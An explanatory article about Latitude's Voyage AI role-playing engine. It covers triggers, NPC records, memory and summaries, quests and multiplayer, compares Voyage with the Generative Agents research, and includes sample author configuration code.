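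Triggers are an author's best way to guarantee a result, as long as both the condition and the effect are mechanical. A trigger in Hollin Bay could remove 5 points of warmth whenever the party is in the harbour after turn 20, and it would work every time. Such effects apply to every player character in the party, so even the one in the oilskin coat would lose warmth.

The author could also write a condition in plain English, such as "the player has learned why the bell rings". Each turn, the engine has a model check whether such conditions are true, but only those that seem most relevant. A trigger's effect can also be uncertain. In one of the wiki's examples, a script counts down the turns of a poisoning exactly but only tells the narrator that the poison does damage. A trigger can subtract health directly, which would be safer.

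The stored records solve much of the problem that AI Dungeon had, because the engine includes the current state of the game in its requests. If the player claims to pull a nonexistent crown out of their bag, a model can check the claim against the inventory. The model still has to detect the contradiction, because VoyageWiki describes no code that rejects the claim.

The records can also contain mistakes. Suppose the narrator writes, for no particular reason, that Tam includes a coil of rope with the harpoon. The inventory task reads the passage and adds the rope, and every model that later receives the inventory treats the rope as a fact. Latitude promises that the AI can't make a recorded fact disappear, but the engine also preserves facts that the AI created by mistake.

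The 2024 paper *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* by Ruoyao Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict how an action changes the state of a simple text game, and found it unreliable. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this is weak evidence about the models in Voyage today. But even rare errors add up in a long game. If a model made one mistake in every thousand inventory updates on average, and the mistakes were independent, a player would have a 63% chance of encountering at least one within a thousand updates.

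### Intra, a smaller game with the same problem

The programmer Ian Bicking faced the same choices when he built Intra, a text adventure he wrote about in 2025. He wanted "ground truth", his term for having code keep track of which room the player is in, whether a door is locked and who has the key. Without it, he wrote, players learn to steer the story until success is the only ending that makes sense, a game he called "Trope Chess".

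Intra's first defence is to rewrite what the player types. If someone enters "Marta and Ama get into a disagreement", a model changes it to the player trying to provoke one. The player can then fail, and no longer decides what other characters do. Voyage's classifier sorts the player's words into types, but VoyageWiki doesn't say whether the narrator then works from the original sentence or a reworded one.

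For any action that isn't trivial, a model in Intra answers a fixed series of questions. It considers whether the action is possible, describes what success and failure would look like, rates the difficulty, and then decides what happens. Bicking found that making the model commit to answers in this order helped it stay neutral and use each answer in its later decisions.

The model also receives a dice roll, but it may base the outcome on the plot instead. Voyage is stricter because its code adds the card to the character's skill and sets the result before the narrator begins.

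Intra is stricter about what a model can change. Most actions add to the story without changing the formal state. Where a change is possible, the game gives the model a specific tag to write and the conditions for writing it. In the first room, for example, the model can unlock the door to the next room if the player tries to open it or works the computer pad. The model still judges whether the player has done so, but it can't add a coil of rope to anyone's inventory, because no tag exists for that. Bicking left inventories and injuries to "a more advanced system". Voyage attempts both, so its models have many more chances to record something that never happened.

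## How characters are created and how they choose what to do

An NPC in Voyage is a written record that the engine stores and several model tasks read or change. VoyageWiki doesn't describe a separate program running for each NPC. When the player meets an NPC, models use its record and the recent story to decide what it tries to do and to write what it says. How independent an NPC seems depends on what its record contains and on the instructions the models receive with it.

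### From a stranger to a full record

If the player talks to a character the world's author never wrote, such as a woman mending nets, one task creates her and gives her a short record. VoyageWiki advises authors to require a specific occupation, a place of origin, a rank, one habit or desire, and one short-term goal that the scene can use. It also recommends supplying naming rules, because otherwise the engine produces names that don't fit the culture.

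A second task fills in the details when she first matters in a scene. It writes public information, hidden information, a personality and a list of abilities. The wiki's sample instructions specify 17 to 22 sentences of hidden information about her background, personality and way of fighting. Her abilities are only descriptions that help the models vary her actions. They are not linked to the abilities in the world file, for which the code calculates bonuses.

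From then on, an intents task determines what she tries to do on a given turn, and an updates task changes her record when something happens to her. In a fight, the number of intents she gets per turn depends on her tier. A weak character gets one, and a boss gets two or three.

| Task | Characters a model invents | Characters the author writes |
|---|---|---|
| Create a short record | Yes | No |
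| Fill in the details | Yes | Probably only if the author marks them "basic" |
| Choose what they try to do | Yes | Yes |
| Update health, status and relationships | Yes | Yes |

VoyageWiki contradicts itself about the second row. Its page on the details task includes authored characters among those the task covers, but according to its page on NPCs, an authored character counts as "detailed" by default, which blocks the task. The second account is more specific, so it is probably right. The NPC page also has a warning that the engine may overwrite the details of "basic" characters, and may reset them if the player hasn't met them for a long time, so the woman with the nets could come back slightly different.

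### Ruth Pell before and after a betrayal

Ruth Pell, the harbour master, matters to the plot, so the author would write her in advance. Her entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "Ruth Pell": {
    "name": "Ruth Pell",
    "type": "",
    "currentLocation": "Hollin Bay",
    "currentArea": "Harbour",
    "tier": "average",
    "level": 3,
    "basicInfo": "The harbour master, a tall woman of sixty in a patched oilskin. She counts the boats in every evening and looks tired every morning.",
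    "hiddenInfo": "She rings the harbour bell at night to draw the monster away from boats at sea. Her brother was on the first boat it took. She fears that the boat owners would take the bell down to protect the boats at the quay.",
    "personality": [
      "answers questions about the bell with remarks about the weather",
      "repays every favour within the week",
      "remembers who broke a promise and never mentions it",
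      "lowers her voice when she is angry"
    ]
  }
}
```

The personality entries describe behaviour because, according to VoyageWiki, this works better than using adjectives. For example, "lowers her voice when she is angry" gives the narrator a specific action to write, whereas it would have to invent one for "stern".

The player helps Ruth repair the quay, and she explains the bell in return for a promise of silence. The player then sells the secret to the boat owners, who take the bell down and dismiss her. If the updates task follows the wiki's sample instructions, her record might change as follows:

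| Part of the record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the player | Friendly | Wary |
| Area | Harbour | Net Loft |
| Public information | She is the harbour master. | She was the harbour master until the owners dismissed her. |
| Hidden information | She has trusted the player with the secret of the bell. | She knows that the player sold the secret. |
| Personality | As the author wrote it | Unchanged |

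The relationship moves along a scale of hostile, wary, neutral, friendly, allied and sworn. Under the sample rules, it normally changes one step at a time, but a betrayal can move it two steps, which takes Ruth from friendly to wary. She would need a further reason to become hostile.

This scale is a suggestion to authors, and the engine may use a different one. The format for authored characters has no relationship field, but the narrator's chat tools can look up an NPC's "relationship status", so the engine must store one during play. VoyageWiki doesn't list the possible values or explain how the initial value is set.

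A faction's opinion of the player has no field either. The narrator may improvise one, but it may not last. An author who wants it to last can track it as a score with a trigger script. In the wiki's example, scores from −9 to 9 are neutral and scores from −49 to −10 are hostile. If betraying Ruth lowers the player's score with the fishing crews by 15 points, a score of 0 falls to −15 and the crews turn hostile.

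When the score enters a new band, the script instructs the narrator to change how all members of the faction behave. The score stays exact, but the script doesn't repeat the instruction while the score remains in that band, so the narrator gets no reminder fifty turns later unless the author adds one.

### The rules that authors add

Many of the instructions that VoyageWiki suggests are meant to correct faults its contributors have seen. For example, without such an instruction, a model tends to give every character within earshot something to do, so too many react at once. The suggested rule lets a character act only if they are present and aware of what is happening. Characters who are not dealing directly with the player must also have a connection to the scene, a reason to act now, and an action that would change the situation.

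Ruth can respond if the player walks up to her after the betrayal, but she probably does nothing if the player only crosses the far end of the quay. Because the rule that keeps crowds quiet also applies to her, she might resent the player for weeks without acting on it.

Another fault is the needless crisis, such as somebody bursting in with news of an attack when the player sits down to supper. The wiki tells authors to require that every intent follow from something already in the story, and to forbid invented deadlines. It also suggests having the model sort each scene into a type, such as conversation, downtime or combat, before it chooses any intents. If the model classifies supper as downtime, the rules for that type exclude an attack.

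A character's hostility in a quarrel has six levels: neutral, aware, engaged, tense, confrontational and combat. It rises one level at a time, and only when the character has a reason. It falls one level at a time when the player backs off. Without these levels, a character such as Tam the fisherman might pull a knife over a mild insult.

Characters also give in to flattery, so the suggested instructions state that NPCs "do not melt at flattery" and that idle conversation never improves a relationship. Gifts, threats, real help, betrayals and shared danger can change it, but only if the recent story shows them happening. This condition also helps prevent false records, since a model that must point to an event is less likely to invent one.

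The wiki's contributors find that the details task also tends to make new characters worriers or sticklers for procedure unless the instructions forbid it. Their sample instructions therefore explicitly prohibit bureaucrats, pedants and moralists.

Models can misread these rules like any other instruction, and some of the samples conflict. One instructs the narrator that strangers know nothing of the player's reputation, while another has a major change in reputation alter how NPCs across regions treat the player within a few turns. If an author copies both, the models get opposite instructions for how a mainland innkeeper who has never heard of Ruth should treat her.

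### Who knows what

Strangers in Voyage sometimes greet the player by name. The model that writes their lines is given the player's character sheet, which doesn't mark the name as something strangers couldn't know. VoyageWiki recommends adding a rule that no NPC knows the name until someone says it aloud or the player gives it.

The narrator needs Ruth's secret to write her convincingly, because otherwise she would have no reason to change the subject when the player mentions the bell. But the narrator also writes the player's conversation with Tam, who doesn't know the secret, and only an instruction stops it from having him reveal it. The wiki suggests that hidden information should shape a character's behaviour but not appear as hints or warnings in quiet scenes.

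Voyage separates some information in code. An NPC can have a visual description that goes only to the image generator, so the narrator can't repeat it. The author can also mark a character as unknown, and the narrator then describes the character without giving a name until a trigger reveals it. The wiki documents no comparable barrier between what one character knows and what another knows.

The player may be able to learn the secret more directly by asking the narrator what Ruth is hiding, because one of the narrator's chat tools retrieves an NPC's full profile, including the hidden information. Latitude may have told the narrator to refuse, but no such rule appears on VoyageWiki.

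### Generative Agents

The best-known research design for such characters gives each one its own memory. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues put 25 characters in a small simulated town called Smallville, all run by the model that ChatGPT used at the time. Each character started from a one-paragraph description. The course text *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still covers the design.

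Every character has a memory stream, a dated list of what it has seen, done and thought. The list soon becomes too long to send to the model, so the software gives each memory a score and sends those with the highest scores:

```text
score = a × recency + b × importance + c × relevance
```

The researchers set all three weights, a, b and c, to 1. The parts of the sum work like this:

- Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. After a day it is about 0.89, and after a week about 0.43.
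- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a model gives the memory when it is new. Tidying a room got 2 and asking someone on a date got 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software turns both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares them.

The software rescales each part to run from 0 to 1, then adds them up. If Ruth worked this way and met the player a week after the betrayal, her memory of it might get 0.4 for recency, 1 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 2.3. Her memory of that morning's breakfast might get 1, 0 and 0.1, a total of 1.1, so the model would receive the memory of the betrayal first.

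Characters with only memories were poor at drawing conclusions. When the researchers asked a student called Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose the neighbour he met most often, although they only passed each other in the dorm. The researchers then added a step called reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, a model read the latest 100 memories, generated three questions about them and wrote general conclusions. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

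A model that decides from moment to moment may send Klaus to lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one, since lunch is plausible at each of those times. To prevent this, each character starts the day with a plan of five to eight parts, which a model breaks down into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The character can change the plan when something happens.

To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and asked 100 people to rank the answers by how believable they were. These people also ranked answers from weaker versions of the system and from paid online workers playing the same characters.

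| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No reflection, planning or memory of events | 21.21 |

Removing the memory of events caused the largest drop, 4.43 points. Removing reflection lowered the score by 3.01 points and removing planning lowered it by 1.24, though these figures may depend on the order of removal. Beating the crowdworkers is a modest achievement, because they were not professional writers and the researchers meant them only as a basic standard. The test also measured answers to questions, and answering questions is easier than staying believable through a long game.

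The team then let the town run for two game days. One character, Isabella, began intending to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 12 others had heard about it and five came. Of the other seven, three had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. News of another character's campaign for mayor spread from one person to eight.

The characters also made mistakes familiar to Voyage's authors. Isabella said the candidate would make an announcement the next day, though nobody had told her so. Another character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. The characters were too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even when it didn't suit her, and over time she adopted other people's interests. Park and colleagues suspected that this came from the training that makes chat models polite and cooperative.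 The same kind of training may explain why NPCs in Voyage give in to flattery.

Simulating those two days cost thousands of dollars and took several days of real time, although models have become far cheaper since.

### Are Voyage's characters "autonomous agents"?

In Latitude's April release, Walton said that Voyage turns NPCs into "autonomous agents with memory, logic, and consequence". One way to test this claim is to compare Voyage with Smallville's design, which has separate parts for remembering, drawing conclusions and planning.

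| Part of the Smallville design | Does Voyage have it? |
|---|---|
| A description of the character for the model to follow | Yes |
| Reactions to what is happening | Yes, through the intents task |
| A separate memory of each character's experiences | Unknown |
| Retrieval by recency, importance and relevance | Unknown for memories, though the engine searches lore by meaning |
| Reflection | Unknown, though the updates task can rewrite hidden information |
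| Plans that last beyond the current turn | Unknown |

Latitude says the World Engine handles character memory but doesn't describe how. The engine also summarises the story as it goes, but a summary of the whole story is not a record of what Ruth herself saw. Each NPC record has a field for an embedding, which suggests that the engine can find characters by meaning. It might retrieve Ruth's record when somebody mentions the bell without retrieving any memory of the evening when the player promised to keep quiet.

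Voyage's NPCs are autonomous in the sense that neither the player nor a script decides what they do next. *AI Dungeon maker Latitude unveils Voyage, a platform for creating AI-powered RPGs* describes a troll who had tied up the reporter's character and then began to complain about his marriage. It also reports that if the player betrays an NPC's trust, the NPC may later avoid the player or become a rival.

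A stronger sense of the word would require a character to pursue her own projects over time, even when the player isn't there. In Smallville, Isabella spent an afternoon decorating a café because her plan included it. The intents that VoyageWiki describes last for one turn, and its suggested rules give them only to characters in the scene. A sample instruction to the narrator says that NPCs pursue their own goals between scenes, but this could just mean that when Ruth next appears, the narrator makes up something she has been doing.

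Neither the weaker nor the stronger version of the claim requires the characters to want anything. Park and colleagues compared their own characters to animated Disney characters, which seem alive but "do not imply genuine agency". The public evidence supports the weaker version for Voyage but doesn't prove the stronger one.

### Research since Smallville

Few research projects have adopted the whole Smallville design. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers from 2023 to 2026, including some about agents in simulated worlds with no human player. In 69% of the papers, the model received facts about the current state of the world, and in 60% it used short-term memory. Only 38% included reflection and 31% long-term memory. The most common design sent a single model the character's description, the recent conversation and the state of the world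 in one request. Voyage divides the work into more tasks, but most of its known components are common in these papers.

One reason is speed. Mian and colleagues found response times from 2.6 to 15 seconds, and each extra step of remembering or planning can add to the wait. A pause of several seconds spoils a spoken conversation but matters less in a game where the player is reading paragraphs. Some projects avoid the wait by having a model write several versions of each line before release and having software pick one during play, but their characters then can't respond to things nobody expected.

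The review also lists the cost of serving many players and the difficulty of testing characters who never say the same thing twice. Its evidence is limited because only 12 of the 42 papers gave enough technical detail to satisfy the reviewers fully, and the field has no shared test of whether a character is believable.

The maker of Friends & Fables, a rival AI role-playing platform, is also working on NPC memory and planning, the focus of an update announced in its *Patch Notes 25.41* (2025). *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality* (2025), a review of work on VR games, cites a study in which players liked emotionally engaging, voice-driven NPCs, but delays and limited memory made it harder to stay immersed.

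*The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026) compared scripted NPCs with NPCs run by a language model in a small game about a campus festival, with 130 people randomly assigned to one version or the other. Players with the language-model NPCs felt freer, but they found the game harder to use and trusted it less. Their version also took more mental effort, and the difference was greatest in open-ended tasks, including building relationships with characters. Overall enjoyment did not differ significantly between the two groups.

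That result may not apply to Voyage, whose players have chosen a game played by reading and typing. For some of them, the effort is part of the appeal. On The NFX Podcast, Walton described trying to recruit a tribe of raiders who distrusted him. Several approaches went badly, and they accepted him only after he offered to fight beside them. He called this kind of persuasion one of the fun things about the game.

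## What the game remembers, and what happens while a player is away

The raiders' trust would have mattered little to Walton if they had forgotten it by the next evening. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the engine has to store whatever a character in Voyage seems to remember and send it to the model again. The memory "across sessions" that Latitude promises therefore depends on what the engine stores and whether it sends the right piece to the model at the right moment.

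Latitude presumably uses "sessions" to mean separate sittings of the same game. VoyageWiki calls the game's story memory "run-specific", so Ruth Pell would not remember a player who starts Hollin Bay over.

### Four kinds of memory

Sending a model the whole story every turn would be expensive in a long game, and eventually impossible. The engine sends a mixture instead:

| Kind of memory | What it holds | How it can fail |
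|---|---|---|
| Records | Current facts, such as health, possessions and where an NPC is | A model records something that didn't happen |
| Recent story | The latest turns, word for word | Older turns drop out |
| Summaries | A short account of events | A model leaves out a detail or changes it |
| Lore | Background that the author wrote before play | The search misses the right entry, or the entry is out of date |

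The engine also keeps the older text that it no longer sends. In the separate chat with the narrator, a model can fetch that text with a tool called `getMoreStory`. A player could ask what Tam charged for the harpoon on turn 12 and get the exact answer. VoyageWiki lists this tool only for the chat, so the model that narrates the next turn may still have Tam remember a different price.

Some changes to the world don't seem to update its stored records. One task updates NPCs and another updates the inventory, but none of the documented tasks revises an existing description of a place. No trigger effect on VoyageWiki's list edits a place or a lore entry either. When the boat owners in Hollin Bay take down the bell, the change appears in the story and may appear in a summary, but the harbour's record still describes a bell hanging at the far end of the quay. Walton's example of good memory was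 a location that is still there a thousand turns later, but a player who returns to this harbour might also find the bell that was taken down.

Temporary conditions have a similar problem. The engine has no built-in record for blindness, fear or poisoning. Unless the author builds one, a blinded character stays blind only as long as the narrating model keeps writing them as blind.

### How Latitude summarises a story

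Latitude hasn't published the details of Voyage's summaries, but *All About the Memory System* explains AI Dungeon's memory system, which Latitude says it adapted from Voyage. The document has no date, so "Voyage" there could mean an earlier prototype. It is still the best public guide to how the company approaches memory.

AI Dungeon condenses the story in two ways:

1. After the player's twelfth action, a model condenses the first six actions and the AI's replies into a short note, called a memory. After the eighteenth it condenses actions 7 to 12, and so on. At least the latest six actions stay as they are, so the player can undo or edit them without leaving a false memory behind.
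2. Every 15 actions, a model updates a running summary of the whole plot. Memories cover the events since the last update. If the summary gets too long, a model compresses it.

The software stores the memories in the Memory Bank. Once the full story no longer fits in the context window, the software uses embeddings to compare the player's latest action with every stored memory, and sends the closest matches to the model. When a player returns to a town, for example, the model receives memories of what happened there. Smallville's software scored memories for relevance, recency and importance, but Latitude describes only a relevance score.

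The bank has limited room, and players on more expensive subscriptions get more of it. When it is full, the software deletes the memories it has used least. A thousand actions produce 165 memories, so a bank with room for 100 would have deleted 65 of them by then. (The 100 is only an example.)

This rule works poorly for grudges and promises. The software retrieves a memory when the player's current action resembles it. If the player promises Ruth to keep quiet about the bell and nobody brings it up for 500 turns, the software will rarely retrieve the promise and may delete it before she has reason to mention it. A trivial memory about the harbour could outlast it because the player walks through the harbour every day.

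The running summary has a different weakness: each version builds on the previous one, so if one update drops a detail, the next will probably not restore it. If each update had a 95% chance of keeping a particular minor detail, the detail would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 updates, or 300 actions. The real rate is unknown and surely varies, since a model is more likely to keep a death than the colour of a boat.

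In AI Dungeon, players can edit the summary by hand, and the model takes their corrections into account in the next update. If they change something much earlier in the story, they have to fix the summary themselves, because Latitude found that re-summarising a long adventure from the start would be too expensive or wouldn't fit in the model's context. VoyageWiki lists no tool for editing Voyage's summaries.

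VoyageWiki confirms that Voyage summarises both recent and older events. It doesn't give the intervals or describe a Memory Bank, so Voyage may retrieve old events the same way, a better way or not at all.

### The keeper's logbook

A record can be right while the summary is wrong, as in this invented example. Joan Kerr, the missing lighthouse keeper's daughter, asks the player to fetch his logbook without reading it. The player promises, sails to the Skerry Light and finds the logbook.

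| Where the game keeps it | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Original story | Joan asks the player to bring back the logbook unread, and the player promises. |
| Inventory | Keeper's Logbook, quantity 1 |
| First summary | The player promised Joan to fetch the keeper's logbook from the lighthouse. |
| Later summary | The player has the keeper's logbook, which Joan gave them. |

The first summary already omits the condition that mattered most to Joan. The later one reverses what happened, and the mistake doesn't show in the inventory because the player has the logbook in both versions. When the player hands it over, a model working from the later summary might have Joan ask why they are giving it back.

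Joan's own record could prevent this. If the task that updates NPCs added the promise to her hidden information, the model would receive it whenever she appears. But a model has to identify the promise as worth recording before the original conversation drops out of the recent story.

The makers of Friends & Fables found that players notice this kind of forgetting. In October 2025 they wrote that players would talk to an NPC, leave, and return to find that the character had forgotten the conversation. They had removed an earlier form of character memory, hoping a more general system would replace it, but had to bring it back. Their game now tags each memory with the characters who should have it, whereas AI Dungeon's memories belong to the story as a whole. Players can also look up what a character remembers. Similar tags would also help with Voyage's problem of NPCs who know things they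 never learned, since software could leave Joan's promise out of what a model receives when it writes Tam's part.

### What authors can protect

Authors can influence Voyage's summaries through a setting called Story Memory, which was still new in June 2026. They write down what the summaries must keep, and the engine adds this to its own instructions. VoyageWiki advises them to think about what would be jarring if an NPC forgot it or mixed it up. In a war story that might be who was wounded in which battle, and in a family drama who is related to whom and which of those ties are secret. For Hollin Bay, an author could write:

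```text
Keep every promise: who made it, to whom, and any conditions.
Keep a list of who knows why the harbour bell rings and how they found out.
```

The first line would probably have preserved Joan's condition. VoyageWiki recommends a short list of essential facts, because a summary has to leave some things out.

For a fact that must not disappear, a trigger is safer. These two would deal with the missing bell:

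```json
{
  "bell_removed": {
    "name": "bell_removed",
    "recurring": false,
    "conditions": [
      { "type": "story", "query": "The boat owners have taken down the harbour bell" }
    ],
    "effects": [
      { "type": "write-boolean", "key": "bell_gone", "operator": "set", "value": true }
    ]
  },
  "bell_reminder": {
    "name": "bell_reminder",
    "recurring": true,
    "conditions": [
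      { "type": "read-boolean", "key": "bell_gone", "operator": "equals", "value": true },
      { "type": "party-location", "operator": "equals", "value": "Hollin Bay" }
    ],
    "effects": [
      { "type": "story", "instruction": "The harbour bell is gone. Only its iron bracket is left." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The first trigger relies on a model to detect that the bell has come down. The value `bell_gone` then stays true for the rest of the game, and the second trigger sends the narrator a reminder every turn the party spends in the village. Triggers like this run after the narration and affect the next turn, so the bell could still appear in the first paragraph after the player returns. If the author removes the location condition, the narrator will always have the reminder in time, but will also receive it where it is irrelevant, such as at sea.

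This method works only for changes that the author thought of. Players of an open-ended game will burn down, repair and rename things that no author anticipated, and the game depends on its summaries to keep track of those changes.

### "The game keeps evolving even after you log off"

Latitude's claim about what happens after a player logs off could mean that the game saves the state of the world, that other players change the world, or that the engine simulates it even when nobody is playing.

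There is good evidence that Voyage saves the game world. The engine stores the player's position, possessions and companions, and keeps the details of a place once a model has written them. On The NFX Podcast, Currier asked Walton whether he could resume the story about the void queen that Walton had played about a year earlier, and Walton said he could. By the end of that story, Walton had taken the queen's crown and a corruption had begun to spread through the kingdom. He described this as a plot he could have continued, and did not suggest that the corruption had spread further during the year he was away.

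In worlds with several realms, the recorded realm and region can stop matching, sometimes after the game restores a session. VoyageWiki gives authors a script that compares the two every turn and corrects the realm.

A saved world doesn't change while the player is away, and Voyage's documented clock stops when they stop playing. The engine counts turns, which it calls ticks, and has no built-in calendar. An author who wants day and night can write a script that converts ticks into hours. In VoyageWiki's example, 24 ticks make a day, and the script notifies the narrator when morning turns into afternoon. If a player of Hollin Bay stops on tick 32, which is eight in the morning, it will still be eight in the morning when they come back three weeks later.

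The other documented systems, including triggers and resources such as warmth, also advance only when somebody takes a turn. NPCs recover health with each day that passes in the story, not in real time. At the wiki's sample setting of 999 points a day, the wounded sea monster would be back to its full 255 points after one story day. VoyageWiki's pages on tasks, triggers and scripts describe no timer that runs on real time and no process that moves characters around between turns.

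GamesBeat repeated the claim about logging off without explaining it, and Latitude's own material doesn't explain it either. Latitude's index of guides for world authors has entries on maps, quests, triggers and custom resources, but none on the passage of time or what happens while nobody is playing.

A world could also catch up when the player returns. VoyageWiki warns authors to convert dates to text or numbers before storing them, which suggests that a script can read the real date, although the wiki doesn't confirm it. If so, an author could try something like this untested script in a trigger that runs every turn:

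```javascript
const now = Date.now();
const last = storage.lastTurn ?? now;
storage.lastTurn = now;

if (now - last > 24 * 60 * 60 * 1000) {
  effects.push({
    type: 'story',
    instruction: 'Several days have passed. Show one thing the fishing crews did in that time.'
  });
}
```

The script checks how long it has been since the last turn. If more than a day has passed, it has the narrator invent something that happened in the meantime. The player might come back to find that the crews have bought a new bell. To the player, this could feel the same as a world that had carried on without them, and it would take one instruction. But the crews would have done nothing until the player came back, and their actions wouldn't follow from any plan or rule.

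Real simulation would cost much more. Each NPC decision would need at least one model request, as in Smallville, so even at today's lower prices Latitude would be paying to run worlds nobody was reading, including those of players who never came back. A company that sells subscriptions has little reason to do that for every saved game.

No documented feature makes a single player's world evolve while they are away. Latitude may have added one since June, or may have meant its claim more loosely. The simplest explanation that would make the claim true is that another player was still active in the same world.

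### Several players in one world

Up to eight people can play together in a party, and Voyage has both public and private servers. During the expanded beta, Latitude gave guests a place on its Discord server to find open games. If one member of a party logs off, the others can keep playing and changing the world.

The engine keeps some facts for each character and others for the whole party:

| Separate for each character | Shared by the party |
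|---|---|
| Level | Realm, region, location and area |
| Health and other resources | The turn counter |
| Traits | Completed quests |
| | Which hidden characters and factions the players know about |

A party therefore has only one recorded position. If four players stay in the harbour while the other four row to the lighthouse, the narrator can describe both groups, but the engine can store only one location. The game also records knowledge for the whole party. Once it marks a secret faction as known, the faction counts as known to every player, even if only one overheard the conversation.

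Triggers treat the party as a unit too. Their effects apply to every character, and a condition about level, health or traits is true if any one character meets it. If a trigger opens a dangerous region at level 10, one level 10 sailor is enough to open it for seven beginners. An author can require everyone to reach level 10 by writing a script, because scripts can read each character's level.

A script that works well for one player can go wrong in a group if its effects apply to everyone. In one of VoyageWiki's examples, a human character reaches a certain level and chooses to turn into a being of fire, frost or lightning. The script reads only the last entry in the list of what the players typed and applies the new trait. In a party of three, it would apparently ignore the first two answers and turn everybody into whatever the last player chose.

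The engine also has no built-in turn order. If one player climbs a rope on the same turn that another cuts it, code can calculate whether each attempt succeeds, but by default the narrator decides which happens first, and that determines whether anybody falls. A tabletop group would roll dice to decide the order. VoyageWiki offers authors a script that shuffles the names of the people in a fight and tells the narrator whose turn it is.

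Even with these limits, shared records make a common game possible. If eight players each had their own model improvising from their own part of the story, one could sell a boat that another was sailing. With shared records, the boat has one owner and one position. On The NFX Podcast, Walton said that he had yet to see a really compelling multiplayer AI product, and that Voyage captures the feeling of sitting round a table with friends. He also said that it is hard to get a Dungeons & Dragons group together because everyone has to find the same free evening. Voyage removes the need for a human game master, but players who want to act together still have to play at the same time.

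### Video world models

Walton contrasted Voyage with Google's Genie. Genie is a world model, an AI system that keeps generating a scene as the user moves around in it. It appears to offer what Voyage does, but with images instead of text.

Walton told Currier that Genie has a short memory, no rules and no multiplayer. He doesn't see it as a rival to the World Engine. Latitude hopes to connect a world model to the World Engine as these models get better and cheaper, much as it now connects language models.

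His figure of 60 seconds for Genie's memory dates from early 2026, when Google had just released the version he was describing. It is the weakest part of his argument because newer models could make it obsolete, but the rest doesn't depend on it. AI Dungeon had the same problem in text, and longer context windows kept the hidden key in the model's context without giving the game a reliable count of the player's coins. A video model with an entire afternoon of memory would still need a way to decide whether a blow landed and to show two players the same result. It might learn to do this internally, but a stored number is easier to check, save and share.

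Connecting the two would be harder than Walton's description suggests. Voyage's records are short pieces of text and numbers, and a picture contains far more detail than they specify. The record for Hollin Bay lists eleven boats in the harbour, but not the position, colour or direction of each one. A narrator can omit those details, but a video model has to draw them, and draw them the same way when the player returns a thousand turns later. To make that possible, either the World Engine would have to store much more about every place, or the video model would need the long memory that Walton says it lacks.

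## Where quests come from

In its April release, Latitude called Voyage the first RPG "where nothing is scripted". But Latitude's list of guides for world authors includes "Design Custom Quests" and "How to make Triggers", and one of the optional parts of a trigger is a field named `script`. How far the two conflict depends on where a player's goal comes from:

| Source of the goal | Example in Hollin Bay |
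|---|---|
| The author writes a quest before play | Tam the fisherman offers money for the monster's death |
| A model proposes a quest or encounter during play | A stranger on the quay wants a crate taken to the lighthouse |
| The player decides to do something unprompted | The player wants to become harbour master |

### A quest the author writes

The author of Hollin Bay could write Tam's quest like this, using the fields that VoyageWiki's *Quests (Advanced)* lists as required:

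```json
{
  "The Thing in the Bay": {
    "name": "The Thing in the Bay",
    "questSource": "Tam",
    "questStatement": "Something in the water has taken three boats since spring, and Tam's cousin was on the last one. The crews have collected forty silver for anyone who can kill it.",
    "mainObjective": "Kill the sea monster.",
    "completionCondition": "The sea monster is dead and somebody has seen its body.",
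    "detailType": "detailed",
    "questLocation": "Hollin Bay"
  }
}
```

A "detailed" quest takes place at a location that already exists. A "basic" quest has a hint instead, such as "nearby new location", and a model makes up the place. The format has no field for a reward, so the player gets the forty silver only if the narrator writes a scene in which Tam pays and the inventory task records it.

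The quest starts out hidden. When a trigger makes it available, the game shows an offer at the end of the turn, and the player must click to accept it. Telling Tam "I'll do it" doesn't count. The offer expires after three turns, or sooner if the party leaves Hollin Bay or if Tam dies, is incapacitated or wanders off. VoyageWiki recommends that the trigger behind an offer fire only once, so a player who lets the offer expire may lose the quest for good.

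After the player accepts, the engine tracks whether they have reached the right location and area, then waits for them to complete the objective. According to *Quests Reference*, a technical guide hosted alongside World Puppeteer, the engine builds a trigger from a detailed quest's completion condition, and a model checks whether the recent story matches that condition. If it does, the engine marks the objective as complete. The trigger's code calls a function named `getHeroesUuid`, a further sign that Voyage grew out of AI Dungeon Heroes.

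The engine ignores the completion trigger until the player accepts the quest. A player who kills the monster a week before talking to Tam might get no credit, because by then the death is no longer part of the recent story.

Authors also decide how players find a quest. The simplest way is to offer it as soon as the player arrives, but VoyageWiki warns that this "makes the world feel scripted". It recommends two triggers, one to set the scene on arrival and another to offer the quest only after the player has spoken to Tam or heard about the lost boats. The quest then seems to come up naturally in conversation.

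### What a trigger can do

A trigger can have up to five conditions and five effects, according to VoyageWiki's *Triggers*. All the conditions must be true at once. If an author adds a sixth effect, the engine drops it without a warning.

| | A condition can check | An effect can change |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where the party is | Where the party is |
| Time | The turn number | Nothing |
| Player characters | Level, resources and traits | Resources and traits |
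| Quests | Which ones the party has completed | Whether one is available, and its progress |
| Knowledge | Whether the party knows of a person, place or faction | The same |
| Story | Exact words, or the meaning as a model judges it | An instruction to the narrator |
| The author's own values | Numbers, text, lists and true-or-false values | The same |

A trigger's conditions can't check an NPC's health, and its effects can't move or kill an NPC. The engine stores the monster's health as a number, but a trigger can detect the monster's death only from the story or from a completed quest.

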